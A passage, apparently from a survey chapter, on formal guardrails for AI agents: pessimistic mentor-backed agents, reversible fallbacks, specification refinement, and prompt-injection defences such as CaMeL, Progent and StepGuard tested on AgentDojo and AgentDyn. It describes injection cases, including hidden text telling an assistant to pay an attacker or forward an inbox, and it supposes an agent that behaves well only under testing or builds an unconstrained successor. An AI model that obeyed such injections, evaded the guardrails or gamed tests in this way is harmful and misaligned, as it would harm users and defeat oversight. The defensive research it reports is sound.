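All these filters need someone to define failure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider an agent whose designers can't list the bad outcomes. Like the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested on bandits, the agent plans for the worst of its most probable world models. This makes it avoid anything unfamiliar, so it sometimes lets a *mentor*, a person or a trusted policy, act in its place. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while needing the mentor less and less. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also very probably never be the first to cause a given event.

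Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) build on this work in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, but induce pessimism in a simpler way. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior beliefs allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of ordinary rewards, familiar behaviour looks safe to the agent. An unfamiliar plan can gain it very little and might yield −L, so it prefers familiar behaviour.

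A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, and otherwise expects 1 at best. Its predicted value is then at most

1 − (L + 1)p.

If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from good strategies it would not have tried.

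The capability theorem concerns *regret*, the amount by which the agent's expected future reward falls short of what the best mentor could achieve from the same position. Regret is *sublinear*, meaning its average per step tends to zero, so the shortfall becomes small on almost all steps. The agent can also outperform its mentors.

The safety theorem measures novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history and stops at exactly the present moment. A short program means that something easily described has just happened for the first time. Suppose E is an event that has never happened, such as the agent disabling its own monitoring. The agent's prior includes a world that behaves normally until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Experience cannot rule this world out before E happens. If E takes K bits to describe, this world keeps a weight of roughly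 2⁻ᴷ. When L is at least 2 to the power K + C, where C is a fixed constant, that weight is enough to trigger the override. The optimising part of the agent therefore never causes E before a mentor does.

Raising L extends the safety guarantee to events with longer descriptions but weakens the performance guarantee. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that safety requires, while the bound on total squared shortfall after T steps includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The total can never exceed T, so with L at 999 the bound is uninformative until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. Covering an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires L to be above 10³⁰. The agent might do much better than the bound, but nobody can run it to find out, because its prior covers every computable environment and no algorithm can compute its decisions. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate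 it.

The guarantee also depends on how safely the mentors behave. If a mentor causes a disaster, the theorem offers no protection, and after enough repetitions the agent may cause the same disaster. The mentors must behave safely even in situations that the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs that a mentor might be unable to stop.

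The constraint blocks good novelty as well as bad. If an outcome is simple to describe and no mentor can achieve it, the agent won't achieve it either. The agent can still exceed its mentors by using familiar means better, but the theorem offers no exception to Collman's claim that permitting unforeseen help also permits unforeseen harm.

### Making a deletion reversible

Sometimes the best fallback is to change the situation so that the blocked action becomes safe. Suppose an assistant clears old files from a company's shared drive, and its specification forbids any state in which a file's contents are lost for good. Oh and colleagues define an action as safe if all its possible results lie in the maximal safe set, so deleting the only copy of a file is forbidden. If the assistant first takes a snapshot, a stored copy of the drive at one moment, deleting the file can become safe because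 its contents can be restored.

| What exists | Delete the file | Delete the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| File only | Blocked | Not applicable |
| File and snapshot | Permitted | Permitted |
| Snapshot only | Not applicable | Blocked |

Suppose the assistant has to delete 40 files, and last night's snapshot contains the current version of 30. The filter permits those 30 deletions and blocks the other 10. As its fallback, the assistant takes a new snapshot, which takes some storage and perhaps a few minutes. This changes the environment so that all 40 deletions are safe, and the filter permits them under the same specification.

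The assistant could delete either copy while the file existed, but now that the file is gone, the snapshot is the last copy and needs protection too. If the company's system erases snapshots after 30 days, the state is safe only if something can renew the snapshot or restore the file before then. A filter that looked only one step ahead would miss this because the loss would happen a month after the deletion.

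Reversing the action also has to undo the harm that matters. If a running program needs one of the files, restoring it later won't undo the outage. And if the company wants the files gone because they contain personal data, keeping a copy means the company still holds that data. In that case the useful action is irreversible, and someone has to decide whether to permit it.

### When the fallback fails

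Stopping is sometimes the harmful choice. An assistant that halts halfway through converting a database may leave it unusable. The safety value function handles this correctly in principle, because it treats doing nothing like any other policy. Before the assistant starts the conversion, the filter should check that the assistant can either finish or undo the work from every intermediate state. If the system is already outside the safe set, no fallback can prevent failure as the specification defines it, but the value function can still identify the action that leads to the least severe failure, provided that ℓ measures severity as well as distance.

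Handing control to a person raises a different problem, because people tire of approving requests. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn from examples, however, the paper gives an algorithm whose rate of asking and added risk both approach zero over time. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic rule that the agent acts alone in states that resemble those in earlier relevant questions and asks in the rest.

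Even if the mentor's share of control approaches zero, the mentor can still have a great deal of work to do. Under the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, if the agent values a reward one step away at 99% of an immediate one, random handovers alone put the mentor in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 26% of the time around the billionth. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to make a proof work, and a practical system would need a different one.

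These theorems also assume that the mentor's answers don't get worse with fatigue. If they do, asking less often may be safer. In an invented example, an assistant proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. A person reviewing all 1,000 might lose concentration and catch only half of the harmful ones, letting 10 through. Suppose a filter instead sends the person only 50 actions, including 18 of the harmful ones, and the person catches nine-tenths of those. About four harmful actions then get through, including the two the filter missed. So when every blocked action goes to a person, a filter's false blocks can reduce safety as well as usefulness.

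Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one too complex for the mentor to take by accident. Asking the mentor "What would you do here?" therefore requires less of them than asking "Is this plan safe?", although it takes more of their time.

Irreversible disclosure is the hardest case. A company can't make a stranger forget a password or a medical record the way it can restore a deleted file, so a fallback has to act before the disclosure. The assistant can save the message as a draft, remove the sensitive passage, or hold the message for ten minutes so that the sender can cancel it. For a password, it can also arrange a replacement in advance, so that the old one is useless if it leaks. These measures make false blocks less harmful, because a harmless message arrives late instead of never. They help less with false permissions, since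 a message is sent without triggering any fallback if the filter fails to recognise the secret in it. When someone asks the assistant to send their medical history to a new doctor, the disclosure is the task itself, so no reversible action can substitute for it.

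## Refining a specification step by step

Fallbacks make each false block cheaper, but a specification that keeps blocking the same harmless work still wastes people's time. Advocates of formal guarantees therefore propose to start with a specification that is plainly too strict and enlarge its permitted set a little at a time. The procedure is a loop:

1. Begin with a small permitted set.
2. Record the harmless actions it blocks.
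3. Propose a change that would permit some of them.
4. Search for harmful actions that the change would also permit, and repair the proposal.
5. Verify the new specification.
6. Deploy it within limits.
7. Monitor the assumptions behind the proof, and withdraw the change if one of them fails.

### An assistant that may write only to its user

Suppose an assistant can read its user's mail and files and send email. Its first specification lets it email only the user's own address. The assistant can send the user summaries and reminders, and it saves anything meant for other people as a draft.

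Suppose the assistant writes 600 messages in its first month: 60 to the user, 450 to contacts the user has approved and 90 to other people. Of the 540 drafts, the user sends 510 unchanged and deletes or rewrites the other 30. The 510 are probably false blocks, although a user in a hurry may send something harmful. Since 430 of the 510 went to approved contacts, the natural first change is to let the assistant write to those contacts directly.

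Before anyone can check this proposal, the designers have to state which harms it must exclude and which facts the guardrail can use. Suppose the guardrail knows four facts about each message:

- whether it is going to the user, an approved contact or someone new
- whether it contains text from a private file
- whether the user or some outside text, such as an incoming email, chose the recipient
- whether the user has confirmed the message

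These facts can combine in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. The designers decide that a message to another person needs the user's confirmation if it contains private text or if outside text determined its recipient.

The first specification permits the 8 combinations addressed to the user. Adding approved contacts without conditions would permit 16, but the designers search these and soon find a harmful one, in which the assistant sends a contact part of a private payroll file without asking. They require confirmation for private text, which leaves 14. In a second search, they find a case where an incoming email instructs the assistant to tell the user's manager that the user is resigning. The repaired rule allows this message because the manager is an approved contact and the message contains nothing private. Requiring confirmation whenever outside text determined the recipient leaves 13, and a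 third search finds no violation.

This method is called *counterexample-guided refinement*. One party proposes a specification, another searches for a case that breaks a stated requirement, and each case found guides the next repair. The repairs here reduce usefulness only slightly, because the assistant can still send any of the three excluded combinations once the user confirms the message.

New recipients are harder to handle because the same conditions would pass the same search, even though none of the four facts shows whether the user mistyped an address. The designers therefore add more conditions.

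| Stage | New recipients of messages | Conditions | Combinations permitted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user | None | 8 of 24 |
| 2 | Approved contacts | The user confirms the message if it contains private text or if outside text chose the recipient | 13 of 24 |
| 3 | Anyone else | The user chose the recipient and confirms both address and message, nothing is private, the message waits ten minutes, and the assistant sends at most five a day | 14 of 24 |

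The third stage adds only one combination, but it might cover most of the 80 drafts that the user sent to new people. This stage still blocks some harmless messages, such as a tax return for a new accountant, which the user would have to send personally.

### A solver that searches for counterexamples

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) automates much of this process for assistants that use tools such as email, calendars and bank accounts. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools. Records of ordinary tasks show where the rules are too strict, and successful attacks show where they have gaps. The attacks are *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in material the assistant will read.

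A program called Z3 then looks for counterexamples. Z3 is an SMT solver, which determines whether any combination of values satisfies a set of logical conditions. For each security requirement, it searches for a record r and a decision v such that

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Requirement(r, v).

In words, r describes a possible situation, the rules lead to decision v in that situation, and v violates the requirement. If the solver finds such an r and v, the language model revises the rules. If the solver proves that no such pair exists for any requirement, an administrator reviews the rules and the developers freeze them for use.

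The researchers tested the refined rules on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 ordinary tasks whose steps often depend on what the assistant finds along the way. Without a defence, an assistant based on the model DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of the tasks, and 8.6% of attacks succeeded. With rules from ten rounds of refinement and human review, it completed 60.0%, and 0.7% of attacks succeeded. The percentages are consistent with a test on all 60 tasks, so some of these tasks had probably appeared in the data used for refinement.

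In a fully automatic version with five rounds and less data, usefulness depended heavily on which model drafted the rules. The assistant completed 53.3% of tasks with rules from DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only 31.7% and 28.3% with rules from two other models. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded in all three cases, so using a weaker model to draft the rules mainly led to more false blocks, which a search for security violations cannot detect.

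Zhang and colleagues refined their rules on one benchmark, AgentDojo. On another, AgentDyn, those rules stopped every attack, but the assistant completed only 10% of the tasks. Refinement had made the rules more useful for the kinds of tasks they were refined on, and much of that gain disappeared on other kinds.

The solver's result also depends on the facts the rules are applied to. In ActGov, a language model supplies some of these facts, such as whether part of a message came from an untrusted source. *VeriGuard* (2025), which turns plain-language rules into program code, shows how such facts can be wrong. One of its rules forbids email to addresses outside the company, and a language model extracts the recipients for the rule to check. In the example given to the model, the text is a request to send a message to one full address and to "Dona Jhonson", but the extracted list contains "dona@example.com",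 which appears nowhere in the text. A proof that the rule rejects outside addresses gives little assurance if the rule checks a guessed address.

### Language models as drafters and critics

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using AI to suggest specifications, criticise those that others suggest, and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. They expected progress in AI to make good specifications easier to write. Researchers have since tested all three uses.

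*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that combines a drafter with two critics. One critic is a conventional program that checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and the other is a language model that judges whether the formal rules match the original instructions. The researchers used the system to translate an 88-rule policy for an assistant that handles medical records. It covered more of the policy than earlier researchers, who had formalized 23 of the rules by hand.

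Mondl and colleagues then applied the new rules to recordings of an assistant doing ordinary tasks. In one setting, the assistant had tried to change a record in 89 runs, and the rules blocked all 89. The number of false blocks can't be determined from the recordings, because the two rules that fired most often required the assistant to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before changing anything, and a live assistant might have complied after the first refusal. The researchers measured how much of the written policy their rules covered, not how much work the assistant could still complete, so they left out the loop's second step, recording false blocks.

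A more expressive policy language can sometimes let a drafter avoid both kinds of error. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a new policy for each request, with rules that can depend on what the assistant has already done. If the user asks the assistant to forward an invoice from Acme, the policy can permit forwarding only a message from Acme that the assistant has read. A list of permitted tools would have to either allow forwarding any message to anyone or forbid forwarding entirely.

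On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, these policies ruled out 64.6% of attacks even if an attacker had taken complete control of the assistant, compared with 32.4% for lists of permitted tools. The assistant also completed more tasks with the policies than with the lists, so the policies are a refinement. On AgentDojo's 97 shorter tasks, it completed one to five fewer than with no policy. Some of the losses came from small misunderstandings. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database called the hotel "London Luxury". Records of false blocks would show such mistakes, but each policy is discarded after one request, so the records help only if the lesson goes into the instructions for writing later policies.

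### Who checks the specification?

A program can be tested against its specification, but Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether the specification itself is right, because the user's intention exists only in the user's head. Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean automatically translating informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check. These range from a few example inputs and outputs to complete descriptions from which a machine can generate the program.

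He proposes measuring a specification with tests before anyone writes the program. A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct result (no false blocks) and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one (no false permissions). To estimate completeness, the tester alters correct outputs and counts how many altered versions the specification rejects. For the email assistant, the tester could take messages the user sent, change the recipient or insert private text, and see which the rules still permit. For the estimate to be reliable, the alterations need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

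One of Lahiri's examples is a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". But a useless program that always returned an empty result would satisfy it. Automated testing found the gap, and adding a requirement that every shared element appear in the result fixed it.

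TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several versions of a program, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method would suit the email assistant. One draft of a rule might define the people a user knows as "approved contacts", and another might define them as "anyone the user has written to". The drafts would give different results for a salesman whom the user once wrote to, asking him to stop calling, and one question about him would show which draft the user meant.

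In a more modest result, language models wrote conditions that caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. Every pass through the loop also changes existing software, which Lahiri lists as an open problem because a specification for a change has to fit the existing specifications.

ARIA is funding tools for this work. ARIA (2025) asked for interfaces that would help experts in a field develop and refine formal models and specifications. Ammann explains that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully. Some of the planned tools would help people state goals they find hard to put into words and show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Others would keep every version of a specification,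 recheck only what a change affects, and use stored counterexamples in the next round. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and so far these are only plans.

Asking the user doesn't settle whose view of harm should count. A user may be happy for an assistant to send hundreds of sales messages that the recipients would call harmful. Ammann also plans research on how the people a system affects could deliberate about acceptable risks, including ways to combine conflicting preferences.

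### What proofs and trials can show

A proof can show that the email assistant's second specification permits no message in the stated class of harm. If the four facts are accurate, the proof covers every message the assistant could write, including its response to an attack nobody has thought of. It does not rule out messages that upset a colleague or give a customer the wrong price, because the designers did not include those harms in the class.

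Trials can provide evidence about such harms. If each message has an independent probability p of causing harm, the chance of n messages without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. At 15 messages a day to approved contacts, one user's assistant would need 200 days. Even then, the bound would allow about five harmful messages a year. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

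Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that travels a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. A car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so the record supports the claim with only about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is about three per million miles.

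The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand messages to ten friendly colleagues give little information about new recipients, and a fixed failure rate can't describe an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Zhang and colleagues write that their transferred rules maintained "absolute safety" because no attack succeeded. But AgentDyn's test set contains 280 attacks, so even if these were independent samples of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.1%.

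Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. In the loop, a proof should cover the harms that designers can define and that would be unacceptable even once. The trials can then estimate the smaller and vaguer harms, where a few failures are tolerable.

### Limited permissions that can lapse

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that changes an assistant's permissions while the assistant works. A language model proposes each change, and an SMT solver compares the actions permitted before and after. A change that only removes permitted actions takes effect automatically, but one that adds any needs approval. An attacker who deceives the language model therefore cannot expand the assistant's permissions unless the approver also agrees.

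In one example, a user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list requires the assistant to read other emails and post a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so it needs permission for both. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also need new permission. The solver can detect that both changes expand the permitted set but not which one the user wants, so the approver has to decide. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval, and attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Operators can configure the system to approve everything automatically, which removes this protection.

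Sapien handles the same situation with less human involvement. If the user explicitly asks the assistant to carry out the items on a list, the policy leaves a gap, and a language model fills it with rules after the assistant has read the list. This removes an approval step, but it lets anyone who can edit the list obtain permissions.

A small permission is easier to approve. The email assistant might start with five approved contacts and a limit of 15 messages a day. Its proof rests on assumptions that someone has to monitor, for example that only the user can add approved contacts and that no mailbox rule forwards the user's mail to someone else. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a backup take over if an assumption fails. Here the backup is the first specification, so if an unapproved address appears on the contact list, the assistant goes back to saving drafts.

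Withdrawing a permission does not undo its effects. If the monitor takes two days to notice the problem, up to 30 messages may already have gone out under a proof whose assumptions were false. Halving either the daily limit or the delay halves that maximum.

### Harms that appear only after permission is given

Some harms cannot appear while an action is blocked. Reviewing drafts can reveal many of the assistant's mistakes before it sends anything, but nobody replies to a draft, relies on it or tries to exploit it. People may also change their behaviour once a system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate the earlier safety record.

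The usual reply is to loosen restrictions on reversible actions first. Designers could let the assistant write drafts, then move messages between folders, then send email after a delay, and only much later send it immediately. Mistakes at the early stages are easy to undo, and they help designers correct the specification. But success with reversible actions is weak evidence that the assistant will handle irreversible ones well. An assistant that files messages correctly may still be bad at deciding what a customer should know. Tiffany and colleagues add that whether an action needs confirmation depends on how irreversible it is and how much risk the user accepts, and that neither can be inferred from the request alone.

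An assistant that recognised tests could behave well at every stage and cause harm only once it had enough freedom. More trials would not reveal the danger, since the assistant would behave well in all of them. A proof about the guardrail would still hold, because it covers everything the assistant might try, whatever its reasons. The proof does not rule out harms outside the stated class, so designers have reason to keep permissions small wherever such a harm would be severe.

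### Pressure to loosen

Companies notice false blocks quickly because customers complain about them. False permissions may go unnoticed for months, so a company that responds mainly to complaints will tend to loosen its rules. Mondl and colleagues encountered friction from formal enforcement in their field tests, and they warn that developers may disable the protections entirely if policies are too narrow.

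Commercial pressure can also distort the trials. Suppose a company tests 20 proposed changes, each of which would cause harm in exactly 0.1% of cases, and adopts any that causes no harm in 3,000 trials. Each change has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A company that reports only the successful change will make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

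Progent's requirement that someone approve every expansion of permissions helps if the approver doesn't profit from saying yes. Permissions that expire also help, because the company has to produce evidence to keep them. Both measures rely on rules the company can't quietly change. Refinement can reduce the pressure to expand permissions, since a specification with fewer false blocks gives customers less to complain about.

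### When a new model arrives

The email assistant needs 200 days to collect 3,000 trials. If its developer replaces the underlying model every two months, each version will complete only about 900, enough for a bound of 0.33%. Pooling trials from 1,000 users would provide 15,000 a day, but these would not be independent if one flaw or attack affected many users. Developers can also give old requests to the new model and compare its answers with the old model's, although this doesn't show how people would have responded to the new answers.

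Dalrymple and colleagues reply that specifications, unlike trials, carry over to new models. This is clearest when the proof concerns a separate guardrail, because a guardrail that blocks private text in unconfirmed messages does so whichever model wrote them. A more capable model may still find harmful actions that the specification permits, so the trials of those actions have to start again.

ActGov provides some evidence for this reply. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of frozen rules with assistants based on four different models, and at most 0.7% of AgentDyn attacks succeeded against any of them. The loss of usefulness varied more. One model completed as many ordinary tasks as it had without the rules, two completed about 3 percentage points fewer, and DeepSeek-v4-pro, which had completed the most without the rules, completed nearly 17 points fewer. Four models are too few to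 establish a pattern, but a more capable assistant may find more ways to reach a goal, including ways that older rules forbid. Its developers would then need to record the false blocks and go through the loop again.

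## What tests of tool-using assistants show

Advocates of refinement hope that a better specification will let an assistant finish more work without allowing more harm, while sceptics expect usefulness and harm to rise together. Researchers have begun to test this on assistants that read email, pay bills and edit files. In most of the tests, the harm comes from prompt injections.

### What a fair comparison has to report

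A defence that stops every attack may do so only by keeping the assistant from completing its tasks. To rule that out, a test should report four figures for the same underlying model: how many tasks the assistant completes without the defence, how many it completes with it, how many harmful actions still succeed, and how many harmless actions the defence blocks. The test should also report how many harmful actions succeed without the defence, since stopping every attack means little if few would have succeeded anyway.

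*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most of these researchers use. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack chat, a bank and a travel agency. Pairing each task with the attackers' goals for its setting gives 629 attack cases. In one, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and hidden text contains an instruction to send money to the attacker.

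After each run, a program inspects the assistant's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts and files. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the assistant might also work on the judge. *Utility* is the share of tasks the assistant completes when nobody attacks it. *Attack success* is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Utility under attack* is the share of attack cases in which the assistant completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

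AgentDojo doesn't count how often a defence blocks harmless actions. Utility may fall because of such a block or because the assistant planned badly under unfamiliar constraints, and a block that the assistant worked around does not affect the score.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind that enforces explicit rules. CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no outside material, and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model extracts facts, such as someone's address, from emails, web pages and files, but has no tools.

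An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks this record and permits or blocks the call. One policy, for example, lets the assistant change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

CaMeL is meant to guarantee that an injection can change a value but not the program. Hidden text might make the quarantined model return the wrong address for Bob, but it can't add a step that empties the user's bank account, and a policy can block anything from being sent to an address from an untrusted source. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three gaps in this protection. CaMeL treats the initial request as trusted, its output can still mislead the user, and information can leak through side channels such as the time a program takes to run.

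CaMeL also lacks a proof that its tracking is sound. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found ways for secrets to leak despite the tracking. CaMeL tracks only the steps a program takes, but a skipped step can also reveal a secret. In one test with the policies switched off, the privileged model wrote a program that followed any instructions in a file, so the file's author could choose the steps after all.

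### What CaMeL's policies cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues later found a much larger drop in performance when they reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of runs using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With its policies on, it completed 37.5% using either model. CaMeL keeps its two language models separate even with the policies off, so these figures measure the effect of the policies rather than of the whole design.

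The policies had little left to prevent, since only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without them. None of the 588 completed runs with the policies on succeeded. In about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack needs an action that the user's task never calls for, so planning before reading outside material is usually enough to defeat it. But AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, and the policies are also meant to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet.

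In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran all 97 tasks without attacks and counted policy blocks separately from other failures. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Its policies blocked between 17 and 26 tasks, and most of the other failures came from poor plans. In the banking suite, CaMeL completed 6 of 16 tasks (37.5%), the same rate that Garby and colleagues found with different models. In the travel suite, its policies blocked at most one task.

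Many of these blocks count as false only because nobody had tampered with the data. To pay a bill saved in a file, the assistant must take the payee's account number from the file. The policy blocks the payment whether the bill is genuine or forged, because the account number comes from an untrusted source. The developers of TypeGuard, a system that enforces similar rules, observe that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard's policies reduced the number of Slack tasks completed from 15 of 21 to 8, compared with 7 for CaMeL.

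Better documentation can prevent some other losses. CaMeL's planner has to write code to read a tool's output before seeing any of that output, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the planner needs a description of the output's format to reach reasonable utility. These descriptions only have to be written once for each set of tools.

### Can better rules recover the lost tasks?

Garby and colleagues built an assistant, Randori, which also plans before it reads outside material. It first tests its program on artificial data, where it can safely fix mistakes. A machine-checked proof shows, roughly, that untrusted data cannot influence anything the rules reserve for trusted data, except through whether the program finishes. If the plan makes no exceptions, it must comply with the rules even if an attacker controls the planning model. The tools' developer still has to label every source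 correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

Randori, using MiMo-v2.5 and allowing no exceptions, completed 54% of the banking runs, while CaMeL with its policies on completed 37.5%. No attack succeeded against either. This looks like refinement, but with only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend more than 20 percentage points either way.

Randori can also make exceptions. The planner may *endorse* some outside data, such as the contents of a bill the user has named, before it sees any. Endorsement raised task completion from 54% to 65% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 62.5% to 75% with Qwen3.7-plus. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the assistant to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the rules block both that attack and the genuine payment.

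Endorsement therefore loosens the specification, though with little loss of safety on this benchmark. The loss would probably be greater in real use, because criminals who knew about the exception would concentrate on forging bills.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a whole plan against rules in temporal logic before the plan starts. If the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns a counterexample that the planner can use to repair it. The rules can require useful work as well as forbid harm, such as eventually resolving or escalating every security incident the assistant opens. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result shows the range of rules CaMeLoT can express, not how useful they are.

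CaMeLoT completed 51 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and CaMeL completed 49, but the two sets of tasks differed. An assistant that had to pass both checks, as intended, would have completed only about 42. The researchers had switched off almost all repair for this comparison, and turning it back on might allow the assistant to complete some of the others.

The systems also differ in who writes the rules. The last row of the table is for the harder AgentDyn benchmark and covers Progent, the system that changes permissions while an assistant works.

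| System and test | Who writes the rules | Completion without and with the rules | Attacks that succeed with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | Developers, as a short program for each tool | 67% and 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, banking, GPT-5.2 | Developers, with exceptions chosen by the planning model | Not tested without, 75% with | 2 of 432 |
| TypeGuard, Slack | Developers, in the code around the assistant | 71% and 38% | 0 of 105 |
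| Progent, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | A language model, for each task | 53% and 7% | 1.7% |

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL, Randori and CaMeLoT all plan before they read, which suits AgentDojo because only 6 of its 97 tasks require an assistant to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which all 60 tasks require such a change. Its tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each involves about three applications. Every task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail.

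The researchers tested existing defences with several models. These are their results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each step | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard, a learned filter | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but checks and permits some departures | 30.0% | 0.8% |

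CaMeL completed no tasks because it commits to a fixed program before the task's requirements are known. Progent often set the wrong permissions when there were many tools, and these errors accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT kept more than half of the unprotected assistant's utility while stopping almost every attack, so allowing some departures from a plan can be much better than allowing none.

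The test may exaggerate these losses. Assistants without protection often stopped to ask the user's permission for steps such as requesting a login code, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. In real use, an assistant could fall back on asking the user. Rules adapted to the work can also do much better, as ActGov's did after being refined on AgentDyn itself.

### A learned guardrail on both benchmarks

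Learned guardrails need no written rules, but they come without a proof of safety. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to judge each tool call before the assistant makes it. The training data include pairs of simulated runs identical up to one risky step, where one run takes a harmful action and the other a safe one. They also include harmless uses of the same tools, so the model doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

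The researchers used one assistant, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for every comparison.

| Guardrail | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 25.1% | 73.3% | 21.2% |
| StepGuard | 90.7% | 1.2% | 66.7% | 9.3% |

With StepGuard, utility is 24 points lower on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, but about 16 of those points are present without any guardrail because AgentDyn's tasks are harder. On AgentDyn, the assistant completed about four fewer of the 60 tasks with StepGuard than without it. Results without a guardrail don't explain the drop in security. Attacks on the unprotected assistant succeeded slightly less often on AgentDyn, yet StepGuard stopped only 56% of them, compared with 95% on AgentDojo. Zheng and colleagues report an average reduction in successful attacks of 77.3% across the two benchmarks, which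 hides this difference.

All five defences that Zheng and colleagues tested let more attacks through on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. One plausible reason is that AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended. But AgentDyn also has longer tasks, more tools and different attacks, and no experiment changes only one of these factors.

*AutoDojo* (2026) comes closer by comparing tasks within AgentDojo's banking suite, using attacks generated for the purpose. Against an unprotected assistant, the attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the user specified the task fully, 23.2% when the user left some of it open, and 66.7% when the user delegated the most. The groups are small, but the rising rates suggest that open-endedness itself makes an assistant easier to attack, so differences in scoring probably don't explain the whole gap between the benchmarks.

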